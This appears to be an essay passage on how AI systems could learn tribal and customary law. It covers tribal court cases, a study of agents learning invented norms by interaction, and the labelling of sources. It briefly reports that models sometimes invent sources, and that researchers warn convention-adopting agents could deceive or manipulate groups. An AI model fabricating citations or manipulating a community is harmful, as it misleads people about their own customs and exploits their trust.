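The laws of the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi, in Michigan, refer to broad principles known as the Seven Sacred Teachings. In a 2022 dispute over membership, the tribal government argued that the petitioners could not sue it. The court relied partly on *Debwewin*, or truth, reasoning that it could never discover the truth of the petitioners' claim if the government silenced them. A broad principle like this can apply to situations nobody foresaw, but it also gives judges more power than a narrow rule would.

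Writing can displace custom even when the community does the writing. In a 2001 case, a Hopi court found that a tribal ordinance conflicted with a custom. The court assumed that the drafters had known about the custom and had chosen to override it in some situations, so it applied the ordinance. The legislature may have wanted this result, but if the drafters had overlooked the custom, the court let their oversight override it.

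Fletcher complains more broadly that tribal codes borrow heavily from federal and state law. In the courts where he sits, all but two of about sixty judges are lawyers, and American law schools teach little tribal law. Courts also demand strong evidence of custom. The Cheyenne River Sioux appeal court, for example, held that a lawyer's assertion was not enough and required evidence from traditional elders, academic experts or other legitimate sources. This requirement guards against invented customs, but it burdens a poor litigant who cannot find a willing elder.

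Fletcher proposes that judges look for custom when a doctrine came from federal or state law, when the nation has not adopted that law in writing, or when written tribal law resulted from colonial pressure or conflicts with custom. An AI system would also need to know where a rule came from, since a tribal code may reflect federal policy more than the tribe's own norms. It would need the court decisions too, but many tribal laws and judgments are unpublished or missing from the usual legal databases. A model may therefore have learned a borrowed rule without the case that adapted it.

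### Learning norms by taking part

People usually learn norms by joining in and noticing what others object to. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using 48 invented norms that were unlikely to appear in any training corpus. Some required a certain format, such as writing more than 400 words, and others required made-up words, such as "brimble" for "because".

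In each trial, three agents discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them ran on GPT-5-nano and followed the norm. The third, a newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B, started without it. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." If it followed the norm, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer more questions correctly. This gave the newcomer a reason to learn the norm, but nobody explained its mistakes.

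With only a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, well below its score when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, mostly failed to follow the norms with only this record.

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a component that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

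- The module rewrites the draft to resemble messages from the established agents.
- The module infers a rule from those messages and then applies it.
- The module estimates what each agent believes the norm to be and revises its own guess.
- The module compares accepted messages with rejected ones.

All four designs substantially improved norm-following, although the results varied widely with the kind of norm and the model that ran the module.

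In another experiment, the established agents had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm required a particular symbol, but the agents also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The module's description of the norm included all four. In general, the better a system followed the real norm, the more of these irrelevant habits it copied. Designs that took rejected messages into account copied somewhat fewer.

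The researchers then gave copying a drawback by capping the newcomer's answers at 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback, but the AI systems generally did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they tried in the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

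An agent that mistakes habits for norms might conclude from a wedding that the bride's uncle must speak first and wear a brown hat. To tell the norm from the habit, it would have to see what happened when an uncle came without the hat. It might wait years for such a case, or cause offence by testing the rule.

The experiment is a limited guide to oral practice. Most tests used a small model as the newcomer, and a current flagship model might do much better. The tests were also entirely in text, without the tone of voice, laughter or awkward pauses that help people recognise a breach. Because the norms were deliberately arbitrary, the newcomer could not work them out from their purpose. In Molepolole, by contrast, people at a hearing question the parties and explain their objections, which should make learning easier.

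Real norms are also harder to learn because people dispute them. The two established agents always agreed on the norm and always enforced it, whereas the Kgatla argued for years over how to divide an inheritance. An agent that learned from one side of that argument would mistake that side's position for the whole community's. Learning from interaction does not avoid codification either, since three of the four module designs produced a written description of the norm, although the description is private to the system and can be revised after the next meeting.

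An agent would also have to listen to family negotiations or hearings, where people may not want a machine present. People who know the agent is learning their rules might state them more strictly than usual, as people do for researchers. Wynn and colleagues add that systems good at adopting a group's conventions could be used to deceive or manipulate its members.

### Naming the source and sending people to others

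A more modest option requires no recordings. When a model's account of a custom comes from a text, the answer can include the author, date and kind of text, along with a suggestion to ask people who know the practice. An answer about Tiv bridewealth might cite colonial-era cases in Bohannan's 1957 book as its source and suggest asking relatives who have recently negotiated a marriage what families expect now.

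The label needs the date someone observed the practice as well as the date of publication, because a new web page may copy an old rule, and a 2019 judgment may quote a textbook that relied on much earlier interviews. The label should also identify who described the custom.

Models often cannot identify which training document a claim came from, and they sometimes invent sources. Retrieval makes labels more reliable because the system has the document's text when it answers. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, found that adding metadata (information about each document) at an early stage improved both the search and the answers. The system still made up some claims and had trouble with questions about time. Errors about time are serious for custom because a rule that was right in 1960 may have been wrong by 2020.

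Lin and colleagues tested a system's accuracy, but there seems to be no published test of whether source labels change what people believe about a custom or whom they ask about it. Many users might ignore a label, since people often do not check what chatbots tell them. A label with a named author and a date could even backfire by making an old account look more authoritative.

To test the labels, researchers could give some people labelled answers and others unlabelled ones, then find out several weeks later whether they had spoken to anyone and what their families had done. Researchers should also check whom the model recommended, because sending every user to the headman would repeat an old bias. Some wives may need the name of a women's legal clinic instead.
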